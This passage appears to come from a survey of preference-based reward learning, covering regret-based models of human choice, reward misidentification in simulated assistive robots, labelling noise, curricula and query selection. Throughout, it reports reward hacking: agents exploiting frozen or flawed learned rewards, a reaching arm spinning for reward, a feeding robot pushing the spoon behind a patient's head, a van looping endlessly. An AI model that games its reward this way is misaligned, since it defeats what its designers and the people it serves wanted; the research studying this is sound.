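Part of the improvement may come from how the method corrects a mistake. If a near miss scores 5 and a real hit scores 4, raising the hit to 6 would satisfy a labeller who prefers the hit, but the near miss would still score 5 and the agent could keep repeating it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore train the correction to lower the score of the rejected behaviour where possible. This suits a handwritten reward that is too generous, but the reward may be wrong in other ways, so they relax the rule over successive rounds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also adds penalties for exploits as they appear, but for language models.

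Continued learning can make a reward model worse if the new data are wrong. In the experiments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the reward model learns from an environment reward signal that includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. A reward model that kept learning would learn the bonus, so for one comparison the researchers froze it after an initial phase and kept training the policy. This was enough when the early data had captured the true reward, but when they had not, as in a small grid-based test called Absent Supervisor, the agent exploited the frozen model and its performance collapsed.

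## When people do not judge by the sum of rewards

The usual formula for training a reward model assumes that people compare two clips by the sum of the rewards in each, called the *partial return*. Labellers often seem to judge by what is about to happen instead, as they did when their preference for promising exploration led Atari agents into reward pits. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. If the clip stops before the crash, the car has lost no points. In a second clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape and loses a few points. The formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but most would presumably prefer the second.

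### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall *regret*. To calculate it, let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a situation $s$, meaning the return that the best possible policy would collect from there onwards. If a clip starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_L$ and collects a summed reward $R$, then

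$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_L)\big).$$

Regret is the most reward the agent could have earned from the start of the clip, minus what it earned during the clip and the most it can still earn afterwards. Perfect play has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it.

The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but puts regret in place of the summed reward. Less regret is better, so the two clips swap places in the difference:

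$$P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}.$$

Suppose a delivery van is six moves from a destination with a reward of 50, and each move has a reward of −1. The starting position is worth 50 − 6 = 44. In one clip, the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split between them. The van that moved closer ends at a position worth 46, so its regret is 44 − (−2 + 46) = 0. The van that moved away ends at a position worth 42, so its regret is 44 − (−2 + 42) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts a 98% chance that a person prefers the van that moved closer.

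The regret formula above applies when each action has only one possible outcome. When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues replace the actual result of each action with its average result. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to drive a van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned an imaginary $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either event ended the run. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1.

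After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants for failing a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep at least once. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these choices better. Its average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. The researchers had chosen many of the pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary clips.

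They then fitted a more flexible formula, with separate weights for the summed reward, the value of the final position and the value of the starting position. With the weight on summed reward scaled to 1, the final position had a weight of 0.94 and the starting position −0.53. The regret model requires these two weights to be 1 and −1, and the usual model requires both to be 0. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it had collected, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model requires.

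Knox and colleagues next used each model to learn a reward from the human comparisons and calculated the best policy for that reward. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often.

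However, the summed-reward model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons to improve it. When they trained both models on the first round of data alone, the summed-reward model's policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. Both scores were the same when they removed only the pairs that included a run ending partway through a clip.

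### The constant that comparisons leave open

Those early endings matter because comparisons of equally long clips can't show whether a typical step is good or bad. Suppose the learned reward is too high by the same amount $c$ at every step. Over two clips of $L$ steps, the difference between the sums is

$$(R_1 + cL) - (R_2 + cL) = R_1 - R_2.$$

The constant $c$ cancels, so it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. But a whole episode of $T$ steps with a true return of $G$ has a learned return of $G + cT$. If episodes vary in length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

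In a hypothetical task, an agent can reach a goal in ten steps for a reward of 5, wander until the 100-step time limit for a reward of 0, or crash at the first step for a reward of -3.

| Behaviour | Steps | True return | Return with 1 added per step | Return with 1 subtracted per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the goal | 10 | 5 | 15 | −5 |
| Wander until the time limit | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
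| Crash at the first step | 1 | −3 | −2 | −4 |

Adding 1 to the reward at each step makes wandering the best policy, and subtracting 1 makes crashing the best. All three versions of the reward predict the same choices between equally long clips, so held-out accuracy on such clips would not reveal the problem. If a constant $c$ is added at each step, wandering beats reaching the goal when $10c + 5 < 100c$, so any $c$ above 0.056 is enough. Crashing becomes best only when $c$ is below −0.89.

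In the van experiment, the cost of a move works like this constant. If the reward model turns the $1 cost into a small gain, the van can gain reward by continuing to drive instead of finishing its delivery, which could explain a score as low as −12.7. The regret model avoids this problem because changing the reward of every step changes which decisions are best, and so changes the predicted preferences.

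The simplest remedy is to make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. A constant added to the learned reward then changes every return by the same amount and can't affect the choice of policy. But hiding the natural end of an episode can remove information that the agent needs. This may have happened in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air.

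Others normalise the learned rewards, pass them through a function that limits their range, or penalise large weights in the network. Knox and colleagues point out that these methods set the constant, but there is no explanation of why the result should match what people want. For example, if normalisation gives the average step in the data a reward of zero, an agent that does better than average earns a positive reward at every step and has a reason to postpone the end of the episode.

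Their own remedy is to extend the clip past the end of the run with empty steps whose reward is fixed at zero. Suppose a van arrives after one move in one three-step clip and after three moves in another. Adding $c$ to the reward for every real move then adds $c$ to the first sum and $3c$ to the second, so a person's choice between the clips gives some information about $c$. The researchers call this imperfect because it assumes that people consider the time after the end to be worth nothing. That assumption would be wrong for a van that could start another paid delivery.

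### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, it may seem surprising that reward models built on summed rewards have worked as well as they have. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. They start from the *advantage* of an action, defined as

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

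where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then playing perfectly. The best action always has an advantage of zero, and a worse action has a negative one.

When the van is six moves from its destination, its position has a value of 44. A move closer gives a reward of −1 and leads to a position with a value of 45. These add up to 44, so the advantage is 0. A move away also gives a reward of −1 but leads to a position with a value of 43, for a total of 42 and an advantage of −2. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages, so a clip in which the van moves away twice has a regret of 4, as before.

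Putting this sum into the regret formula gives the usual preference formula, with advantages in place of rewards. A reward model trained on regret-based choices will therefore learn the advantage function, if the network can represent it. It will score a move closer at 0 and a move away at −2, although both have a true reward of −1.

Mistaking a perfectly learned advantage function for a reward function doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and the agent gets it by always choosing the best action. The mistake can speed up training, because the agent learns at once whether a move was good instead of waiting for the reward at the destination. In simulations, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

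Problems begin when the best action no longer scores exactly zero everywhere. The constant is one possible cause. If the model adds 1.5 to every score, a move closer scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. The van can then keep driving back and forth indefinitely, gaining 1 on each round trip, whereas arriving would end its rewards. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step would still drive to the destination, because the constant raises both scores equally.

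Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent did better from the highest total available on any loop (a route that returns to its starting point). An agent that maximises the sum never finishes if some loop has a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Either behaviour can be right or wrong, depending on the task.

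Adding empty steps after the end of a run brought the best action's score closer to zero but didn't remove the problem. According to the paper, learned scores often still give agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a run. All the labels in these experiments came from a program that followed the regret model, so the experiments show what happens if people judge by regret but don't add evidence that people do.

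An advantage function also depends on the environment in which people judged the clips. If the van's destination moves across town, the old scores may still favour driving to the old address, whereas a correctly learned reward for making the delivery would remain valid.

### Why the simpler model is still in use

The main practical argument for summed rewards is that they are easy to calculate. Regret depends on the best policy for the current learned reward, and that policy can change whenever the reward model updates. For the van, Knox and colleagues approximated the necessary values using the optimal policies for 70 other reward functions, which would be much harder for a robot with many joints. Training with regret was also slower, and its loss was unstable. *Contrastive preference learning*, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the repeated calculation by using the regret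 model to learn a policy directly from the comparisons.

In at least one setting, wrongly assuming that people judge by summed rewards is also less harmful than wrongly assuming that they judge by regret. Knox and colleagues generated labels with one model and trained with the other on 100 random grids. The summed-reward model did better on regret-based labels than the regret model did on labels based on summed rewards.

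The regret model may assume too much about what labellers know. Someone who has never controlled a robot arm may not know the best action, so they may be unable to judge how far the arm fell short of it. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people understand how the environment will respond to every action. It proposes an intermediate model, in which people extrapolate from what they see in the clip.

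*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses another alternative, the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the final position to the summed reward but ignores the value of the starting position. The people in the van experiment gave the starting position about half the weight that regret requires, which puts them about halfway between this model and regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue.

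Comparing whole runs avoids much of the dispute. If both runs start in the same place and continue to the end, the starting values cancel and there are no future rewards left to anticipate. The two models then make the same predictions, provided that actions have no random effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs in their work on repairing handwritten rewards so that they could test their repair method without also testing whether it had the right model of human choice.

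Comparing whole runs doesn't solve the problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking on average, but it would not be if the prize were 9. With either prize, a labeller who reliably prefers the larger sum ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, so the labels can't show whether the agent should gamble. In a simulation with a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, each model learned from labels that followed its own assumptions. The summed-reward model produced a near-optimal policy in none of ten grids, while the regret model did so in all ten.

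### Training the labellers

Experimenters can also try to make people's answers fit the formula, rather than changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using randomised experiments with the delivery van. In one, they showed each clip's summed reward to 39 people and its regret to 43 others, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but the choices of each group that saw them moved towards the corresponding preference model.

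This method requires the true reward, which experimenters normally don't have, so the researchers also taught people to calculate either regret or the sum of rewards themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups' choices again moved towards the model they had learned, but only the regret training led to better policies. The people who had learned to add up rewards gave answers that fitted the usual formula better, yet the policies trained on those answers did comparatively poorly.

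Regret was also harder to apply to a new task. After training with the van, participants judged clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth under different rules. Those who had learned to add up rewards continued to do so, but the judgments of those who had learned regret were no closer to the regret model than the control group's. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. Rewording the question required no training, but had a statistically significant effect for only some combinations of model and task.

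*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a small study in which five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour. The experimenters showed each clip's total reward on the screen to help with close calls. In one kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect. The paper gives no count of such choices. Regret might explain some of them if the clumsy movement left the agent in a worse position. But if the volunteers simply disliked how the movement looked, switching to the regret model would not help, because the reward that the experimenters treated as true left out something people cared about.

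## Assistive robots that learned the wrong cue

A reward model can go wrong even when every label follows the true reward exactly. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained three simulated robots on such labels, and two of them still failed almost every time. The third, which had to feed a patient with a spoon, succeeded more often but could end up moving the spoon behind the patient's head. An enlarged version of the study appeared in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. *Reward misidentification* means that a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy that maximises it behaves badly.

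### Perfect labels and poor policies

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. In the feeding task, a robot has to get food into a patient's mouth without spilling it. In the scratching task, a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm, which means touching the right spot, moving the tool between touches and not pressing too hard. Each task had a handwritten reward, which the experimenters used as the true reward.

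For each task, Tien and colleagues generated 324 trajectories of very different quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program compared every pair of trajectories by true return, which gave 52,326 comparisons. Another 60 trajectories, made the same way, supplied the test comparisons. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers. The researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

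| Task | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Only the feeding robot improved much with more data. Its success rate was 6% with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The scratching robot's success rate never rose above about 1%. The reaching robot's true return fell from −12 to −43 between the middle and largest datasets, although held-out accuracy rose slightly.

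Counting comparisons also overstates how much information the reward model had. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories. Comparing the same trajectories in more combinations gives no information about behaviour missing from all of them.

### Why the optimiser is not to blame

A trained robot can behave badly because the learned reward is wrong or because the training algorithm fails to maximise it. Tien and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by scoring both policies with the learned reward.

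In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the competent policy, which had trained on the true reward. It earned 45 points against 3 in reaching, 277 against 124 in feeding, and 17 against 10 in scratching. If the learned reward had been right and the training algorithm had got stuck, the competent policy would have scored higher. A better optimiser might have found behaviour with an even higher learned reward, but the learned reward would not have steered it to the competent policy.

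HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, provides an example of optimiser failure. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again scored the worse policy higher. With 52,326, the policy trained on the learned reward still ran badly, but the learned reward correctly gave it a lower score than the competent policy, 191 points against 816, so better training could have improved it. Tien and colleagues think the reward model did better here because HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input.

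### The cue behind each behaviour

The reaching robot learned to spin. Its reward model took the speeds of the two joints as inputs, though the true reward does not depend on them. In the training data, speed correlated slightly with the true reward, and the model gave it a small positive weight.

A small weight can have a large effect on the reward if its input can become very large. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the reward for each unit of speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5 units, this adds at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes which trajectory is preferred. A policy that spins at 300 units gets 3 per step. The reward for reaching the target is limited because the distance can't fall below zero, so at a high enough speed, spinning earns more.

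The feeding robot's mistake involved an input that did matter. The reward model received the position of the spoon relative to the mouth as a signed distance, which is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other. The true reward depends on the absolute distance, which ignores the side. An invented example shows how a model could confuse the two:

| Position of the spoon | Signed distance (cm) | True reward (minus the absolute distance) | Learned reward (the signed distance) |
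|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training: far in front of the mouth | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Training: closer | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Training: almost there | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Training: at the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training: beyond the mouth | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| After training: behind the head | 30 | −30 | 30 |

The two rewards agree on the four training positions. Held-out comparisons between similar positions would also give the learned reward an accuracy of 100%. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the true reward starts to fall but the learned reward keeps rising, so a policy that maximises it pushes the spoon further back. Tien and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how the learned reward responded to each input. Its response to the signed distance stayed positive almost throughout, whereas the response of a correct reward would have turned negative beyond the mouth.

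In the 2022 version of the study, the feeding robot also learned to seek contact of any kind, including with the patient's head and torso. Successful feeding involves touching the patient's mouth and applying a little force, while many failed attempts involve no contact.

The scratching robot circled its arm without scratching. Its learned reward increased with the signed distance from the itch in two directions and with two inputs for the arm's last joints. None of these inputs shows whether the tool has scratched the skin. A scratch requires the tool to be close to the itch, to have moved since the last contact, and to press gently enough. Tien and colleagues suspect that instead of learning this combination, the model relied on a few inputs that correlated with success throughout the trajectory.

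### Irrelevant and missing inputs

Many of the reward models' inputs were irrelevant to the true reward (8 of 13 in reaching, 21 of 40 in feeding and 23 of 42 in scratching). Removing them generally improved the policies. In reaching, for example, a model that doesn't receive joint speed can't reward it directly. Feeding didn't improve, because the model's main error there involved the spoon's distance from the mouth, an input it needed.

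In a more extreme example from the 2022 version, the researchers replaced the usual inputs with a few handmade quantities that corresponded to parts of the true reward, and trained a simple linear reward model on 2,000 comparisons. The resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of feeding attempts and 90.7% of scratching attempts. Performance fell when they added the raw observations back, even though the model then had strictly more information. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the irrelevant inputs are random noise.

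Removing an input that matters can be much worse. When Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.04. The robot still brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth, but it spilled the food. Its reward model had given extra weight to one joint angle and two parts of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. The 0.97 is higher than the 0.60 in the main results, probably because this test used a larger reward model.

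A policy trained on the true reward could feed the patient without observing the food directly, but the reward model needed the missing information about the food to explain the labels. The labels here were correct, whereas in the earlier case of the robot hand, people lacked information about the grasp.

The scratching robot had the opposite problem. Its reward model received all the information needed to tell whether a scratch had occurred, but didn't learn how to combine it. Adding more comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs didn't fix this. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch. But that input required someone to write a program to detect scratches, which is a large part of the work that learning from comparisons was supposed to avoid.

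### Larger models and mistaken labels

Performance improved steadily with the size of the reward model only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. On the reaching task with the same amount of data, performance first improved as the model grew, then fell below that of the smallest model. With 780 comparisons, larger models generally did worse. A larger network can represent a more complicated reward, but it can also fit more accidental patterns in the same trajectories.

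Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of labelling error. They focused mainly on a labeller who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and therefore errs mostly when two trajectories have similar true returns. Fewer than 3% of these labels were wrong, but policies trained on them performed worse than those trained on perfect labels. Increasing the dataset from 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons lowered performance further, although the share of wrong labels barely changed.

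Labelling errors did more harm when the reward model also had irrelevant inputs, which gave it more ways to fit the wrong labels. For the feeding robot, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the situations and actions in the reward model's training data and those that the policy later produced. Labelling errors raised this divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with the irrelevant inputs, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

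Which comparisons a labeller gets wrong can matter as much as how many. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares errors spread evenly over all pairs with errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs. It uses RIME, a method that detects and corrects labels that strongly disagree with the reward model's predictions. In one condition, the simulated labeller gave wrong answers on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. With 30% of labels wrong, HalfCheetah's average return was 182 in this condition, compared with 473 when the errors were evenly spread.

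RIME can't easily detect wrong answers in this case because either answer roughly fits the reward model's predictions when the model is uncertain about a pair. These comparisons are also the most useful for training the model. But in Walker, a simulated walking robot, the same kind of error did less harm than evenly spread errors at the 30% rate. Each result averages five runs, with large differences between runs. The methods without an error filter often did as well as RIME or better.

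Errors on nearly identical pairs can be harmless. Li and colleagues also used a vision-language model to label image pairs for Cart Pole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The smallest model they tried chose the wrong image in 46% of comparisons, but the agent still learned a reasonable policy. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, so the model could still distinguish an upright pole from a fallen one. When the same share of errors was spread evenly across comparisons, the agent failed completely.

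### Two remedies that failed

Because the bad policies had moved away from the behaviour in the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising this. They trained a classifier to distinguish situations and actions in that data from those the policy reached, and used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried multiples from 0.01 to 10, but none improved the policy, and both its performance and the reward misidentification became worse.

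The classifier was also a learned model, and it stayed frozen while the policy trained, so the policy could exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the reward model. The usual KL penalty for language models doesn't rely on a classifier, so this result is not strong evidence against it.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons of the policy's own behaviour. In each round, the program compared ten new trajectories from the current policy with one another and with the older ones. The researchers then updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model made few errors on test comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly.

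This result is harder to reconcile with the Atari experiments, in which continued labelling prevented persistent reward hacking. One difference is that the Atari agents received new labels throughout their main training, whereas these robots had already trained on a faulty reward before the first correction. That may have made the bad behaviour harder to unlearn, but the experiment didn't test this. It does show that adding clips of the current policy is not always enough, even when the labeller makes no mistakes.

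### Choosing comparisons that separate the cues

Another approach is to look for comparisons in which the true goal and the false cue would lead to different preferences. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks for this purpose in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the agent in the training data always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and a policy could earn the learned reward by stopping anywhere.

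A useful extra comparison would include an agent that stopped in the wrong place. The IMPEC method uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which trajectory to examine next. It then collects enough comparisons to place that trajectory in a single ranking of all trajectories examined so far. The ranking implies many other preferences without more comparisons, because a trajectory that is preferred to the tenth-best is also preferred to everything ranked below it.

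In a version of the task with lava to avoid, IMPEC earned an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the ordinary method. The ordinary method's results varied widely between the five runs because some reward models learned the goal and others learned the false cue. This suggests the data didn't clearly favour either explanation. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. In the remaining task, finding the right door, every method did poorly.

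Robots can learn the wrong cues even from a complete ranking, as they did when Tien and colleagues compared every pair of their 324 trajectories with perfect labels. IMPEC can help only if the available data include a trajectory that distinguishes between the possible explanations for the preferences. For the feeding robot, this might be one in which the spoon goes past the mouth.

### Asking labellers for their reasons

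When the data don't separate two cues, a labeller can say which one mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. The researchers then swapped the colours. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons from camera images had mostly learned to prefer red, so its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, well below the 50% it would get by guessing.

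Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, or vector, $\psi$. The reward model represents each trajectory as another vector, $\phi$, and splits it into two parts:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The first part lies along the direction of the reason, and the second contains everything else. If $\psi$ is $(1, 0)$ and $\phi$ is $(3, 2)$, the parts are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Training makes the reward from the first part predict the labeller's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from the second part to be the same for both trajectories in each pair. If colour is in the second part, it can no longer explain the choice.

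The model also learned from tasks in which the larger cube was blue. The reason stayed the same across tasks while the colour changed, which helped the model separate size from colour. With four tasks and camera images, accuracy on picking after the colour swap was 96% with reasons and 53% without them, so varying the colours was not enough on its own. In a simpler version that used measurements instead of images, accuracy was 82% with a reason for every comparison and 78% with reasons for only a quarter of them. Policies trained on the new rewards also succeeded more often after the colours changed.

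These experiments were in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons. People may give vague reasons, or misjudge why they preferred a clip. Reasons might also help less with the feeding robot than with the cubes. A reason such as "the spoon was closer to the mouth" would direct the model to distance, which it already used. The model would still have to learn that the reward should fall once the spoon passes the mouth.

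Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, collected reasons from real people, but used them to change how strongly each label counts. Users compared clips of a racing car and could say that they rejected one because it was unsafe, for example because the car drove onto the grass. In the paper's example weighting, a preference based on safety gets a label of 1 and an ordinary preference gets 0.75. The cross-entropy loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the summed rewards differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

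The reasons made driving safer, though they sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety. But a stronger label doesn't identify which part of the clip was unsafe. If cars in the training clips left the road only on sharp bends, the reward model could still learn to penalise the bends instead of the grass.

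## The order of tasks and questions during training

Labellers can only compare behaviour that the agent has already produced, so the order of training partly determines whether later clips correct a false cue, such as the sharp bends in the driving example. Researchers call the order in which training presents tasks, data or questions a *curriculum*.

Experimenters can design a curriculum of tasks, which starts an agent on easy tasks and moves on to harder ones, and a curriculum of questions, which determines which clips people compare and when. Training the reward model online adds an unplanned curriculum, because each batch of comparisons changes the learned reward, which changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the next batch of clips. All three can change the agent's final behaviour even if every label is correct.

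### A goal that was always on the right

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach a goal at one end. The true reward is 1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for a step away. The reward model receives two inputs for each step. One, $c$, is 1 if the step brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 if it didn't. The other, $d$, is 2 for a step to the right and −2 for a step to the left. The learned reward is $w_c c + w_d d$, and both weights start at zero.

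During training, the goal is always on the right, so every step to the right is also a step closer to the goal, and $d$ is always twice $c$. Each training update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so $w_d$ grows twice as fast as $w_c$. If training stops when a step to the right scores 1, the weights are $w_c = 0.2$ and $w_d = 0.4$. The model predicts every held-out comparison correctly as long as the goal stays on the right.

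When the goal moves to the left end, a step to the right scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and a step to the left scores −0.6, so the agent walks away from the goal. This result depends on the units of the inputs. If $d$ had been 1 and −1, the two weights would have been equal and both steps would have scored zero.

Mixing left and right goals from the beginning would fix the reward model, because only the true reward fits both kinds of comparison. Introducing the left goals later may not fix it, because the policy has already learned to walk right. When the goal is on the left, both clips in a pair will usually show the agent walking away from it. The labeller correctly calls a tie, and the reward model learns nothing about walking left. If one clip in 100 shows the agent walking left, only about 2% of random pairs contrast the two directions. Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons removes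 the effect of their order, but doesn't add the missing comparisons between walking left and walking right.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Task curricula are most useful when the agent rarely receives an informative reward. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) studies a simple task in which an agent must intercept a target, and varies how close the agent must get to receive an informative reward. Starting with easier versions of the task helped only marginally when the agent received informative rewards often, but when these were rare, it sometimes couldn't learn without a curriculum.

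The agent needed a curriculum most when it also tried to save effort. Doing the task and saving effort can produce competing solutions, and an agent that settles into the worse one may not leave it. A good curriculum made rewards more frequent and steered the agent away from bad solutions. A learned reward usually gives a score at every step, so a curriculum might not speed up training much, but it could still determine which solution the agent finds. The interception task used a known reward. When the reward is learned, the order of tasks also determines which clips train the reward model, as it did in the corridor.

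The order in which a reward model learns from different kinds of data can matter too. *Residual Reward Models* compares two ways of combining demonstrations with preferences to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. When a reward model was trained on demonstrations and the same network was then trained on preferences, the robot's success rate stalled at 20%. When the reward model learned from demonstrations was left unchanged and a separate network was trained to add a correction, the success rate reached 100%.

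The paper attributes the stall to the abrupt change in the network's training objective, which can damage what it had already learned. It also cites distribution shift between the demonstrations and the robot's own behaviour. However, the successful method changed the structure of the reward model as well as the order of training, and it limited the size of the correction. The comparison therefore shows that training on different kinds of data in sequence can fail, but not how much of the failure is due to the order.

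Different people's preferences can also supply a curriculum. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a reward model for each user and compares its method with several others, including one that trains a policy separately for each user. All the methods receive the same preference data, so better labels cannot explain any difference between them. An experiment to isolate the side effects of task order would also have to keep the tasks and training time the same and change only the order.

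### Choosing which clips to compare

The simplest way to choose a question is to pick two clips at random. The 2017 method instead picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Entropy-based selection picks pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50.

Reward models can be uncertain because their predictions differ or because they all give each clip an even chance of being preferred. Suppose three reward models each give the first clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. For another pair, they give 10%, 50% and 90%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so entropy-based selection treats them as equally useful. Disagreement-based selection picks only the second pair. For the first pair, all three models predict similar rewards for both clips, so a label may not add much.

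In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) compared all three methods using simulated labels. On a four-legged walking task, both uncertainty-based methods did better than random selection. On two simpler tasks they did no better, which is consistent with the earlier Atari results.

In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues also let the agent explore for 10,000 steps with no task before asking the first question. An untrained agent mostly twitches, and people find it hard to say which of two clips of twitching is better. While exploring, the agent earned a reward for reaching situations far from those it had already visited, so the first clips showed more varied and coherent movement. This exploration improved results on the four-legged task, and adding it to the 2017 method helped on two of the three tasks tested.

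PEBBLE's other main change was to recalculate every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past steps with the reward each one earned, and train on them repeatedly. If the reward model gives a near miss a score of 1 and later lowers it to 0, the stored reward is still 1 unless it is updated, so the agent can keep learning a behaviour that the labeller has already corrected. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using algorithms that train only on fresh experience, but these need much more of it.

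With 1,400 simulated comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. The 2017 method was rebuilt with a newer training algorithm and given at least as many comparisons, but it fell short of an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true reward.

Lee and colleagues also labelled some clips themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task that had taken about 900 in 2017. They used another 200 to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum score on a handwritten reward by walking on one leg.

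### Questions about what the agent is doing now

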